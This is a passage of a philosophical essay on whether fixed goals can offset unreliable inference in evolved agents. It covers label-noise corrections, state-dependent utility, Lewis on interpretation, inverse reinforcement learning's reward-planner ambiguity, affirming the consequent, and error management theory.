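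No other fixed threshold would suit both places, since the first requires 0.32 and the second 0.07. If the animal faced equally many rustles in each, its best compromise would be the threshold for a prior of 0.25, which is about 0.14. It would then flee too soon in the first place and too late in the second. But its average loss from a wrong choice would never exceed about 0.9, whereas the threshold of 0.32 can lead to a loss of up to 3.8 in the second place. Fixed goals can therefore limit the damage from a changing error even when they can't remove it.

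A designer might avoid this problem by making the goal depend on the place. The agent could count a predator as 3.1 in the forest and as 13.7 in the swamp, and nobody would have to revise the goal. This works if the agent always knows where it is and the designer knows how common predators are in each place. The agent would have no value to use in a place the designer left out.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), a mathematical study of classifiers trained on mislabelled examples, similarly shows that when a fraction f of the labels is wrong, part of the correction is to weight each example by 1/(1 − 2f). If f varies from case to case, the weight must vary too. Cases with 10% of their labels wrong need a weight of 1.25, and cases with 40% wrong need a weight of 5.

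### Reversals and relabellings

Some errors much worse than base-rate neglect are easier to offset by changing goals. How easily an error can be offset depends on whether the same operation always turns the true probabilities into the believed ones.

Suppose a table of numbers M describes the error. The entry M(t, s) says how much of the true probability of state s the agent mistakenly gives to state t. In matrix notation, q is proportional to Mp. Suppose also that M is invertible, which means that someone who knew M could work back from Mp to p. Then for each action one can solve

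Mᵀu(a) = b(a)

where Mᵀ, the transpose, is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Written out, the equation says that for each true state s, M(t, s) × u(a, t), added up over all the states t, must equal b(a, s). The agent's expected value for an action is then proportional to

(Mp) · u(a) = p · (Mᵀu(a)) = p · b(a)

where the dot means multiplying state by state and adding up. The right-hand side is the true expected benefit, so the agent ranks its actions correctly.

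The choice of u does not depend on the true probabilities p, so one fixed goal works in every environment with the same M. Whoever sets the goal has to know how the agent goes wrong and what each action is worth in each state, but not how likely each state is. A wrong prior can also be represented by an M, a diagonal matrix whose entries are the ratios of assumed to true prior for each state. This M changes when the true prior does, and the old goal then stops working.

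The algebra comes from research on mislabelled data, and its use here for beliefs and goals is original. A learning program has a loss function, which sets the penalty for each kind of mistake. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) gives a general treatment of data corrupted by a known process. It proves that if a linear operation can undo the corruption, the loss function can be changed so that its average on the corrupted data equals the original function's average on the clean data, whatever the clean data are like. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proves a version of this result for neural networks that sort examples into many classes.

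Reversal is the simplest case. If an agent believes there is a predator with probability 1 − p when the true probability is p, exchanging the values of the two states corrects its behavior. The agent then dreads staying where there is no predator, doesn't mind staying where there is one, and flees whenever it should, whatever p is. Van Rooyen and Williamson's formula for two classes leads to the same exchange when every label is wrong.

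Elkan calls a table of costs reasonable only if it penalizes a wrong answer more than a right one in both classes. If this fails for only one class, the best policy is to give the same answer every time. He leaves the case where it fails for both classes to the reader. In that case, the classifier should act only when the probability is low, which is also how a classifier that got its probabilities backwards would have to behave.

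A change of goals can also offset reversal when there are more than two states. Suppose there is food under one of three stones, with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A counter-inductive agent might subtract each probability from 1 and halve the results so that they add up to 1, which gives 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45. If it wants to lift a stone with nothing under it, it will choose the first stone, where the food most probably is. With this goal, it will choose the stone most likely to have food under it whatever the true probabilities are.

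The same method works for consistent relabelling, in which each state looks like some other state and no two look alike. A creature that sees tigers as rabbits and rabbits as tigers can run from what it takes for rabbits and chase what it takes for tigers. In principle the method also works for complicated scenes like Law's ledge and chasm, if each real scene always produces its own imaginary one. But the goal would need a value for every action in every imaginary scene, and Law is right that it's hard to picture an evolved creature with such a goal.

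These cases refute the universal form of Law's claim, that no set of desires could make an unreliable form of inference adaptive. An agent that reverses its beliefs exactly once before acting is about as unreliable as a reasoner can be, yet one fixed goal suits it in every environment. The result does not cover Law's hominid B, who reverses each step in a chain of reasoning, so the number of reversals varies from question to question.

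Even an invertible error can be hard to offset in practice. Suppose the animal puts the chance of a predator at 0.8 when there certainly is one and at 0.3 when there certainly isn't, and its belief rises steadily in between. The equation gives staying near a predator a value of −28 and staying in safety a value of +12, although the true benefits are −20 and 0. If the two beliefs were 0.51 and 0.49, the values would have to be −510 and +490. With values this large, small mistakes about the beliefs can have large effects. If the beliefs were really 0.52 and 0.48, an animal with those values would flee only when the true chance of a predator was above 0.275, when it should flee above 0.05. The same change of 0.01 in each belief would move the first animal's threshold only to about 0.067.

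Van Rooyen and Williamson also find that the corrected losses grow as the corruption comes closer to erasing the difference between the classes. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* suggests blending the table with one that changes nothing before inverting it. Doing this for an agent's goals would keep the values moderate but leave part of the error uncorrected.

### States that look the same

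If the animal's two beliefs were both 0.5, no values would work. It would believe the same thing whether or not a predator was there, so it would act the same way. M is not invertible in this case, because nobody could work back from the belief to the truth.

The same happens to Law's creature that sees tigers as rabbits, if it also sees rabbits as rabbits. Suppose eating a rabbit gains the creature 2 and staying near a tiger loses it 20. Over one meeting with each, it misses out on 2 if it runs both times and loses 20 if it stays both times, so it falls at least 2 short of the best outcome, whatever it wants. Van Rooyen and Williamson prove more generally that if two possible states of the world produce the same observations and no single action is best in both, any method of choosing must do worse than the best action in at least one of them. Law's hominids are in this position when they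 imagine the same white line at the ledge and at the chasm.

Merging states does no harm when the same action is best in all of them. A creature that can't tell lions from tigers loses nothing if it should run from both. With fixed goals, an unreliable rule can discard much of the information about its environment and still work, as long as it separates the states in which different actions are best. But a distinction that didn't matter in one environment may matter in another. If the creature moves to a place where the lions are tame and the tigers are not, it will need to tell them apart, and its rule discards the information it would need to do so.

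*Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2023) shows how to correct a loss function when the usual inverse does not exist. The correction uses a table of the probability of each true class given the observed label. The creature would similarly value an apparent rabbit according to how often apparent rabbits turn out to be tigers. If one in 21 is a tiger, staying is worth about +0.95 on average, so the creature should stay. If one in six is a tiger, staying is worth about −1.7, so it should run. The correction works where those proportions hold, but the creature would need new values each time it moved.

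### Evidence counted twice

An agent can also keep all the information in its evidence and still distort the probabilities in a way that no M describes. Suppose it hears the same rumour from two neighbours who both got it from one traveller, and treats their reports as independent. If it does this with everything it hears and starts from even odds, it squares the odds. True odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, which raises the probability from 75% to 90%, and true odds of 10 to 1 become 100 to 1. The error is larger for some beliefs than for others, so no fixed multiple will correct it.

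This doesn't matter for a single kind of decision, because the agent's odds still rise whenever the true odds rise, so one threshold on its beliefs matches one threshold on the truth. The animal that should flee at true odds of 1/19 would have to flee at believed odds of 1/361. It would do so in every environment if it counted a predator as 362 instead of 20.

Elkan recommends a similar remedy for naive Bayesian classifiers. These treat all the features of a case as independent evidence, so their probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases correctly. He suggests experimenting to find which threshold on the classifier's own scale matches the one its user wants.

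When the same goals have to serve for different kinds of decision, they come into conflict. Suppose the agent can bet on whether a river will flood this year. It wins some sacks of grain if the river floods and loses one sack if it doesn't, and each sack benefits it equally. It should accept a prize of one sack if the true odds of a flood are above 1, and a prize of three if they are above 1/3. When the true odds are 1 and 1/3, the agent believes they are 1 and 1/9, so it makes the right choice in both cases only if it values a prize of three sacks at 9 times a prize of one.

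Now suppose the agent can have either one sack for certain or a bet that gives three sacks if the river floods and nothing otherwise. It should take the bet if the true probability of a flood is above 1/3, which means true odds above 1/2. When the true odds are 1/2, the agent believes they are 1/4, a probability of 1/5. To choose correctly, it has to value three sacks at 5 times one sack, which it can't do if it also has to value them at 9 times.

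It might seem that the agent could escape by valuing grain differently in flood years and dry years. Let one sack be worth F in a flood year and N in a dry year. The first kind of bet requires three sacks to be worth 9F in a flood year. When the agent believes that the chance of a flood is 1/5, it should be indifferent between the second bet and the sure sack, so

1/5 × 9F = 1/5 × F + 4/5 × N

which makes N equal to 2F. But the agent might also bet on the river not flooding, and by the same reasoning F would then have to equal 2N. Both can be true only if grain is worth nothing. One could give each bet a value of its own, regardless of what it pays, and get the agent through a short list of bets this way, but every new bet might then need another value.

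### The same run at two prices

In the goals that corrected for base-rate neglect, the penalty for fleeing is 0.2 when there is a predator and 1.8 when there isn't. The run is equally tiring in both cases, so the animal values the same outcome differently in different states. Adding a constant to all the values for one state can make the penalty the same in both, which is why the simpler goal of being less afraid was available. But a constant can equalize only one outcome. If the animal might also eat a berry in either state, the advantage of eating over running would have to be nine times as large when there was no predator.

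Economists call such goals *state-dependent utility* and study them in ordinary people. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) notes that insurance economists commonly assume that how much someone values money depends on their health. The paper also describes a local expert who thinks a certain candidate will win an election, but who would be so appalled by the result that she wouldn't care about any money she won on it. Her bets would mislead anyone who tried to learn her forecast from them.

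Tsakas gives a similar example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. She values extra money more if he recovers. Suppose she thinks he has one chance in three, and money is worth twice as much to her in that case. She will make the same bets as someone who thinks his chances are even and values money equally either way. This follows from the compensation formula, because the same choices fit any belief that leaves every state possible if the utilities are adjusted to match.

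Leonard Savage, the American statistician whose theory of subjective probability economists still use, acknowledged this in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, which Tsakas quotes: "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it". The usual response is to assume that people value money equally in every state, which selects one belief from the many that fit. Karni and Schmeidler show in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, using a version of Savage's framework, that the probabilities are not unique without this assumption.

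An agent's choices among ordinary bets are not enough to separate its beliefs from its goals. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises an earlier result of Karni and Schmeidler by adding a second set of preferences, over lotteries that combine states with prizes. Tsakas reports that Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane let the agent compare lotteries in different states. For example, one might ask the paralysed man's wife whether she would rather have a sum of money with her husband well or a larger sum with him still paralysed. Nobody can offer her that choice, and Baccelli concludes that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices.

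Tsakas disagrees that hypothetical choices are necessary. In his proposal, the husband joins a drug trial in which he has an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. Once the wife knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so her conditional bets on the treatment reveal her beliefs about it. Suppose these bets show that she puts the chance that he got the drug at 60% if he recovers and 45% if he doesn't. For the overall chance to be 50%, she must think he has one chance in three of recovering. She must also put his chance of recovering on the placebo at about 27%. This calculation assumes that she combines her beliefs according to the rules of probability, which an agent with an unreliable rule of inference may not do.

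The ability to offset a change in beliefs with a change in goals depends on the agent maximising expected utility. Mononen shows in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* that in many models where agents choose in other ways, their choices determine both their beliefs and their utilities, even if the utilities depend on the state. A related limit applies when an agent squares the odds, because the weights it multiplies by its values are then no longer a fixed linear function of the true probabilities.

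## Whether reversed beliefs with reversed desires are errors at all

If an agent's choices fit more than one combination of beliefs and goals, it is not obvious why we should ever describe its beliefs and desires as reversed. Law's hominid B eats because he thinks eating will kill him and he wants to die. But if we watch him only at meals, his behaviour also fits the more ordinary description that he thinks food keeps him alive and he wants to live. If behaviour helps determine what a belief is about, B may not be mistaken about food, and we may have misdescribed a normal desire to live as a desire to die.

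Boudry and Vlerick illustrate this with an old calculator. Swapping the labels on the 3 and 4 keys does not change which key stands for 3, because that depends on how the key is connected to the rest of the machine. Law may likewise have swapped two labels, "believes that eating kills" and "wants to die".

The objection also applies to the apparent counterexamples to Law's universal claim, such as the creature that sees tigers as rabbits and rabbits as tigers. If such creatures' beliefs are accurate but wrongly labeled, they don't show that goals can make unreliable reasoning beneficial.

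### The thirsty man

Law himself supplies the main premise of this objection, that a belief's content is linked to the behaviour it produces. *Naturalism, Evolution, and True Belief* (Law, 2012) calls such links conceptual constraints on content.

He illustrates the idea with an invented points system. A state counts as a certain belief if it scores at least 30. It gets 20 points for each of two useful behaviours it causes and 15 for a property unrelated to behaviour, and it loses 12 if it causes a certain harmful behaviour. A second belief has its own scale, on which a state gains points for harmful behaviours and loses them for a useful one. No single property is essential to either belief. But natural selection favours creatures that behave usefully, so it will tend to favour creatures with the first belief over those with the second.

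Law then applies this to the thirsty man who walks five miles south. The only water he can reach is there, so the belief that best fits his walk is true. If he has no concept of miles or south, he may just believe there is water "thataway", which is also true. If he had walked north, he would probably have believed the water was there, and he would have died. So natural selection favours the true belief along with the useful walk.

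In this example we know what the man wants, but a man who dreaded water and thought it lay to the north might also walk south. Law's constraint therefore rules out the reversed belief only if something else rules out the reversed desire. We could tell which belief and desire someone has by changing the desire. If B began wanting to live instead of die, he would stop eating, and we would learn that he had thought food was poison. But we can't run this test on a creature whose goals are fixed.

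### Is the constraint probable?

Miller accepts that some constraint of this kind would help Law, but says Law gives no reason to think one exists. He compares Law to a defence lawyer whose client, Liam, appears on film at the scene of a robbery. The lawyer suggests that Liam has an identical twin with a history of similar crimes. A twin would explain the film, but this doesn't help Liam without some reason to think the twin exists.

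Miller also estimates how probable Law's constraint is, given naturalism and evolution. He imagines an opposite constraint that links useful behaviour with false beliefs, and sees no reason to think it less likely than Law's. So if there is any constraint, the chance that it is Law's is at most 0.5. Miller thinks there is probably no constraint, so the probability of Law's is below 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

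He adds a dilemma. A strong constraint would make it impossible for Paul to run from a tiger because he wants to pet it, yet people sometimes benefit by accident from false beliefs. A weak constraint would only make true beliefs more likely, which may not be enough. For example, if Paul's beliefs about tigers had one chance in ten of being true, a constraint that tripled the odds would raise this only to one in four.

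The figure of 0.25 is the least convincing part of this reply. Law's constraint connects a thirsty man's walk south with a belief that there is water to the south, and that belief is true only because there is water there. The mirror-image constraint would have to connect the same walk with a belief that the water is somewhere else. Nobody interprets other people this way, so there is little reason to treat the two constraints as equally likely. If Law's constraint is part of the concept of belief, it holds whether or not naturalism is true, and it isn't an extra fact about the world like the existence of a twin.

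Miller is right that Law doesn't argue for the constraint. Law calls it a suggestion and says only that many people find it intuitively obvious. The dilemma also has some force, because Law proposes the weak version, and a single action fits a great many interpretations. But fewer fit what an agent does over a lifetime. In a comment under Law's paper, Paul Braterman considers someone who thinks a mauling would be delightful and that running away will get him one. This person would soon discover that the tiger gets closer when he runs slowly. He would then slow down, and we could tell him apart from someone who fears tigers. B is harder to identify this way, because surviving his meals doesn't correct his belief.

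### Lewis on interpretation

Other philosophers have worried that behaviour fits too many interpretations. *Radical Misinterpretation*, by Elliott, sets out David Lewis's theory of how the physical facts about a person could settle what that person believes and wants. In a simplified version, we look for probabilities and utilities that together make sense of what the person would do after any course of evidence. Lewis expected this requirement alone to "underdetermine the assignment of content very badly".

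Lewis therefore added presumptions about what people are apt to believe and want. A basic craving for a saucer of mud, for instance, would be unintelligible. In his view, these presumptions help determine the content of a belief, as well as helping others work it out. If an ordinary description fits B's behaviour equally well, they count heavily against saying that B wants to die and expects the opposite of whatever he has seen.

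Lewis's theory allows for a single creature whose beliefs really are reversed. Elliott explains that, for Lewis, a brain state gets its content from what it typically does in creatures of that kind. Suppose B were an exception in a species of ordinary hominids, and he ate because of a brain state that makes all the others refuse food. He might then believe that eating kills. But Law asks about a whole species that evolved this way. B is typical of that species, so there are no ordinary hominids to compare him with.

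### One policy, three explanations

Computer scientists face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to build machines that learn what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation, which is called the person's *policy*. The observer must split this policy into a reward function, which represents the person's goals, and a *planner*, which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

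For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So the policy alone doesn't rule out any reward function.

Suppose a hominid eats when he has meat and hunts when he has none. The table adapts three of Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions to his case.

| How he chooses | Reward for eating when he has meat | Reward for leaving the meat | Reward for hunting when he has none | Reward for resting |
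|---|---|---|---|---|
| He eats and hunts out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

All three rows produce the same behaviour. In the first he wants nothing, in the second he gets everything he wants, and in the third he always does what he likes least. None of them includes a wish to stay alive. A more ordinary explanation is that he wants to live and plans sensibly. But this also has a reversed version, in which he wants to die and always does what a sensible planner who wanted to live would do. A machine meant to give him what he wants would take his food away if it adopted this last explanation.

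Watching him in more environments would not help, because the observer already knows what he would do in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the better-known difficulty of inferring a rational agent's goals. An observer can narrow those goals down by seeing how the agent acts in many different environments, but this method fails when the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

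The reversed twin is a better reasoner than he sounds. To always act against his wishes, he has to work out what would keep him alive, which takes the same knowledge of hunting and food that someone who wants to live needs. His planner contains a reliable planner with the goal reversed. B's counter-induction is different because B reverses each link separately and so sometimes reverses twice.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't win

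Simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer an ordinary explanation to its reversed version, because two minus signs are enough to turn one into the other. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out its planner and reward function. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the table consists of little more than the policy and a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

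These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short. Inventing a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character would require already knowing which explanation is sensible. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but have not proved, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than those in the table. It would have to include how strong each human bias is and why, for example, an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so any explanation includes choices that the behaviour does not determine. Even if this conjecture is false, the problem of the minus signs remains.

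They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them. Since people often agree about what others want, they must share some such assumptions. Lewis's presumptions serve much the same purpose. In a related debate about what words refer to, Williams (2007) connects Lewis's separate preference for some meanings over others with his account of simplicity, and describes conditions in which this preference gives the wrong answer.

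Looking at an agent's internal reasoning may help us tell what it believes and wants. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards in his hand would beat hers. Bob is playing very confidently, but she stays in. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. Her action fits both explanations, but a printout of her reasoning would seem to show whether she was relying on the cards or on Bob's behavior. That works only if the names in the printout mean what they appear to mean, so we would still have to answer the question of content.

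The two Alices would also act differently if Bob looked nervous. The one who wanted money would stay in, but the one who wanted to lose would expect to win, so she would fold.

### Where an error still shows

B's failure to hunt is harder to explain away than his eating. If we say that he wants to live and knows that food sustains him, we have to explain his staying at home by a false belief that hunting brings no food. If we say he knows that hunting brings food, we should expect him to hunt, and he doesn't. We could instead say that he only enjoys eating whatever is in front of him and likes staying at home. He would then have no false beliefs, but he would still starve by pursuing those goals.

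The result about planners therefore doesn't prevent us from investigating benefit. We may be unable to tell from an agent's behaviour whether its goals or its reasoning are bad, but we can tell whether it does well, because benefit is a standard independent of both. B's trouble appears when he has to combine two steps, but it could also appear when his surroundings change. For example, if his neighbours brought him meat every day, he would eat it and seem just like an ordinary hominid until they moved away.

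Boudry and Vlerick concede in a note that one can always contrive an exception to Law's constraint, such as an agent whose internal compass is exactly reversed. Such a man might believe that water to his south is to the north, and still reach it because he walks south when he means to walk north. If he steered by the midday sun, knowing it was in the south, he would walk away from the water. If he were also wrong about the sun and every other sign of direction in the same way, he would always reach the water, but it would be hard to say why his word "north" did not mean south.

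This gives Law's claim some unexpected support. If fixed goals offset an error in every environment and every chain of reasoning, we may have no grounds for calling the reasoning unreliable. But a defender of Law can't rely on this too heavily. If we redescribe every rule that succeeds everywhere as reliable, the claim that no unreliable rule succeeds everywhere is true by definition, and no example could count against it. We can learn more from errors that goals only partly offset, because anyone can observe their consequences.

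Even a fully offset error can matter if someone else relies on the agent's beliefs. Suppose a robot stores a number labelled "chance that the path is safe", but the number goes up when there are signs of danger. The robot's values are also reversed, so it avoids every hazard, and one could say that the number really measures danger. But a colleague who trusts the label and uses the number to choose her path will walk into the hazards that the robot avoids.

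## Invalid rules that are useful without help from goals

An agent with normal desires can benefit from a rule that often misleads it, depending on how often the rule is wrong and how serious each mistake is. Lemos's birds take any noise other than birdsong as a sign of danger, and they need only an ordinary wish to avoid danger for this rule to help them. Hominid B, by contrast, had to want death before his counter-inductive beliefs would make him eat.

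### A wet street as evidence of rain

Someone who affirms the consequent sees that the street is wet, remembers that rain always wets it, and concludes that it has rained. Suppose it rains on one night in five, and a lorry washes the street on one in ten of the other nights. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it has rained, given a wet street, is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

In a second town with the same weather, the lorry comes on eight in ten of the nights without rain. The chance is then

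0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24

In both towns a wet street makes rain more likely, so the premises are always some evidence for the conclusion. The mistake is to treat them as proof. The strength of the evidence depends on the lorry, which the rule leaves out.

Suppose that whenever the street is dry, the same person also concludes, validly, that it hasn't rained. In the first town he will be right about the weather on 92% of nights, compared with 80% for someone who always assumed no rain without looking at the street. In the second town he will be right on only 36%, so he would do better to assume no rain without looking.

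Whether the rule benefits him also depends on how much he gains when it is right and loses when it is wrong. Suppose rain brings up mushrooms, and he walks to the wood whenever he thinks it has rained. If a wasted walk loses him 1, the habit benefits him on average in the first town when a successful walk gains him more than 0.4, and in the second when it gains him more than 3.2. With a gain of 5, the rule is useful in both towns, even though three-quarters of his conclusions in the second are false. With a gain of 1, it is useful only in the first. He has the same ordinary desire for mushrooms in every case. For Law's hominid on the plane, one false conclusion could do far more harm than a wasted walk.

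Affirming the consequent stops being useful in any environment if an agent applies it to every conditional it accepts. For example, "if the moon is made of cheese, then either the moon is made of cheese or the street is wet" is true whatever the moon is made of. If the street is wet, the consequent is true too, and the rule then yields the conclusion that the moon is made of cheese. An agent could reach any conclusion this way. People avoid this because they don't reason from such conditionals. They mostly think of conditionals that link a cause to a fairly distinctive effect, which are the ones where the rule has a chance of working.

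### How often people accept the inference

Psychologists usually test affirming the consequent with letters and numbers, so that knowledge of the subject can't help. A participant might read that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other, then learn that a card has a 2 and say whether it must have an A. Schroyens and Schaeken's meta-analysis (2003) pooled 65 such experiments with 2,774 participants. Oaksford and Chater compare several models of these results in *Conditional Probability and the Cognitive Science of Conditional Reasoning*. About 97% of participants accepted *modus ponens*, the valid inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B". The average fitted values of three of the models each imply that about 65% accepted affirming the consequent.

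Later figures are similar or higher. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning* (Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird, 2019) analysed 39 experiments with 2,378 participants and left out anyone who rejected modus ponens. At least 56% of the others affirmed the consequent. The figure was at least 70% when people stated their own conclusion and at least 51% when they judged one supplied by the experimenter. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, participants judged two examples of each kind of inference. They correctly rejected affirming the consequent only 18% of the time, compared with 37% in an earlier study, so the acceptance rates were about 82% and 63%.

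Some of these people may not have been reasoning badly. The most common pattern that Ragni and colleagues found, in 42% of participants, was to accept all four standard inferences from a conditional. All four are valid if "if" means "if and only if", which is often what people mean. Oaksford and Chater's *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* (2009) gives the example of a promise to pay someone £5 if they mow the lawn, which suggests that they won't get the money otherwise. But this reading can't explain the answers of at least 14% of participants, who affirmed the consequent but rejected the inference from "not A" to "not B", even though the reading makes both valid.

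Oaksford and Chater think people judge how probable the conclusion is, much as one would use Bayes' theorem in the wet street example, though they doubt that anyone does the actual calculations. Their probabilistic model accounted for about 85% of the variation in the pooled results. A model based on logic accounted for 56%, even though it allowed for both meanings of "if" and for random mistakes. In earlier experiments, when they and a colleague changed how common A and B were, people's willingness to accept the inference changed as the model predicted.

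Ragni and colleagues reject this account. They found that the inferences a person accepts depend on one another more than they would if the person judged each separately, and they favour theories in which people imagine the possibilities that a conditional allows. The two accounts differ on how people reach the conclusion, but on either one, the experiments with changed frequencies suggest that people do not apply the rule blindly.

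### Jumpy mice

An agent that reasons perfectly about rain will still be wrong sometimes, and some mistakes do more harm than others. The philosopher Stephen Stich used this in 1990 to argue that natural selection may favour an unreliable way of forming beliefs over a reliable one. An animal that infers danger from the slightest sign will have more false beliefs than one that waits for better evidence, but it may leave more descendants, because "it is often better to be safe (and wrong) than sorry". According to Schechter's *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, Stich credits the point to a 1981 paper by Elliott Sober.

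Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, uses two mice to illustrate how an invalid rule can be useful. One runs whenever anything approaches, including the shadow of a plane. The other runs only from things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers. The first mouse is usually wrong that a cat is approaching, but the second won't survive its first encounter with a cat whose whiskers aren't visible. But if food is scarce and running uses a lot of energy, the first mouse may starve.

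Nanay distinguishes two kinds of reliability, using terms from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. *Cartesian reliability* is the chance that something is true, given that the agent believes it. *Jamesian reliability* is the chance that the agent believes something, given that it is true. The watchman looking for wanted criminals has a Jamesian reliability of 0.95 but a Cartesian reliability of only 0.16. The jumpy mouse also has high Jamesian and low Cartesian reliability. Raising one kind tends to lower the other, and the best balance depends on what the animal is looking for and where it lives. An animal that lives among poisonous berries and predators needs to have few false beliefs about food and to miss few predators.

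The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied to Stich that false beliefs are an advantage only in rare circumstances. Nanay disagrees and extends Stich's argument to most of what animals represent. His example is a creature that can digest only apples and eats whatever is red and round. It in effect affirms the consequent: apples are red and round, this is red and round, so this is an apple. The creature does well where nothing else is red and round, but badly where there are red, round, poisonous mushrooms.

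Nanay makes an exception for properties that a creature must judge correctly in order to act. To eat the apple, the creature must know where it is, how big it is and roughly how heavy it is. To run from a cat, a mouse must know which way the cat is coming from. Nanay argues that a creature can't err on the safe side about these properties, because a mistake in any direction spoils the action. He adds that correct judgement is necessary even when the action is a bad idea. Someone who catches a hand grenade dies because he judged its position correctly, but he would have needed the same judgement to duck.

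Nanay also claims that the two kinds of reliability don't conflict for these properties. He argues that if an animal nearly always recognises each position when something is there, it can't often be wrong when it takes something to be in a particular position. This follows only if recognition is perfect. Suppose that one attack in a hundred comes from the air and the rest from the ground, and that the animal judges the direction correctly 95% of the time in both cases. When it thinks an attack is coming from the air, it is right only 16% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the watchman. But it still judges the direction correctly in 95% of all attacks, so the example doesn't undermine Nanay's main point that a hair trigger can help an animal detect a cat but not locate it.

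### Biased beliefs or cautious decisions

The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle, among others, have developed the point about unequally harmful mistakes into *error management theory*. The theory holds that where one kind of mistake has regularly done more harm than another, evolution will have biased people towards the less harmful one. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson asked whether the bias has to be in people's beliefs. Someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% may know that it probably won't rain.

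As before, an animal that loses 1 by fleeing and 20 by staying near a predator should flee when the chance of a predator is above 5%. It could do this by estimating the chance accurately and weighing the two losses. Or it could believe that there is a predator whenever the evidence puts the chance above 5%, and flee whenever it believes this. An animal using the second method has many more false beliefs than one using the first, but both flee on the same occasions.

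The two animals behave differently once they have to use the belief for another decision. Suppose an animal loses 8 points by moving to a new burrow and 20 by staying in one that a predator has found. It should move when the chance of a predator is above 40%. At a chance of 10%, the first animal flees for the moment but keeps its burrow. The second believes that there is a predator, so it flees and also changes burrows, losing 8 points to avoid an average loss of 2.

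A stronger attachment to its burrow would stop it moving. But it would then also stay when the chance was 90%, because it has the same belief at 90% as at 10%. No fixed strength of attachment is right for both. The bias therefore works only when a single decision depends on the belief. It fails for the same reason as Paul's wish to pet the tiger, which was harmless until the rule behind it produced other beliefs.

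A biased belief can also make an already cautious decision too cautious. The animal that neglected base rates fled far too often, because its ordinary fear of predators already allowed for the harm of meeting one, and the bias added a second safety margin.

McKay and Efferson conclude that error management theory can explain biased beliefs only if it also assumes that something prevents the agent from forming accurate ones. This assumption is plausible for a mouse, since working out an accurate probability takes time and brain tissue. Stich makes a similar point about the resources reasoning requires, and Papineau, in *The Evolution of Knowledge*, agrees that people need methods that are quick and tell them about things that matter. Spending a month counting the blades of grass in a garden would produce accurate but useless knowledge. However, Papineau doubts that the need for quick, relevant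 methods excuses the mistakes people make in reasoning experiments. He thinks it is easy to imagine ways of thinking that would solve the experimental puzzles correctly and be just as quick and informative overall.

### Why deduction may be different

The simplest evolutionary argument for human rationality is that true beliefs help people survive, so evolution must have given us reliable ways of reaching them. Feldman (1988), in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, defends this argument against some of Stich's criticisms, which he thinks rest on unsupported interpretations of psychological experiments. But he still rejects the argument, because we might lack rational strategies even if they are an advantage, and because natural selection doesn't have to favour reliable strategies, even most of the time.

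Schechter accepts that the fittest way of forming beliefs is not always the most reliable, but he argues that deduction is a special case. A valid conclusion adds no information to its premises, so he first explains why deduction is useful at all. He says it puts information into a form that an agent can act on. For example, someone may come to believe, from different sources and at different times, that the water is either here or over there and that it isn't here. They have no reason to walk over there until they put the two beliefs together.

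Three features of deduction make him think that evolution favoured accurate rules. The first is that deduction is general-purpose. Believing that a predator is near on slight evidence is useful, because missing a predator is much worse than a false alarm. But an agent uses the same rules of deduction to reason about predators, food, mates and the weather, and which mistake is worse differs between them. So there is no obvious direction in which to bias the rules. An agent with accurate rules can still be cautious about predators when it decides what to do, as the animal with accurate probabilities was.

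Schechter's second consideration is simplicity. Our ancestors needed rules that worked for the limited range of subjects they cared about and took little effort to store and use. Schechter argues that rules that worked for those subjects but failed for astronomy or soufflés would have been more complicated than valid ones, because they would have needed extra conditions to limit where they applied. The simplest rules that met our ancestors' needs happened to work everywhere, so evolution produced general rules as a by-product.

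This is a good argument against restricted versions of valid rules, but it does not exclude affirming the consequent, which is as short as modus ponens and needs no extra conditions. Only its mistakes could have kept it from becoming a rule of deduction. Schechter regards most human errors in deduction as slips by people whose underlying rules are sound. But an inference that more than half of people accept is hard to dismiss as a slip, unless many of them read "if" as "if and only if" or treat the conclusion as only likely.

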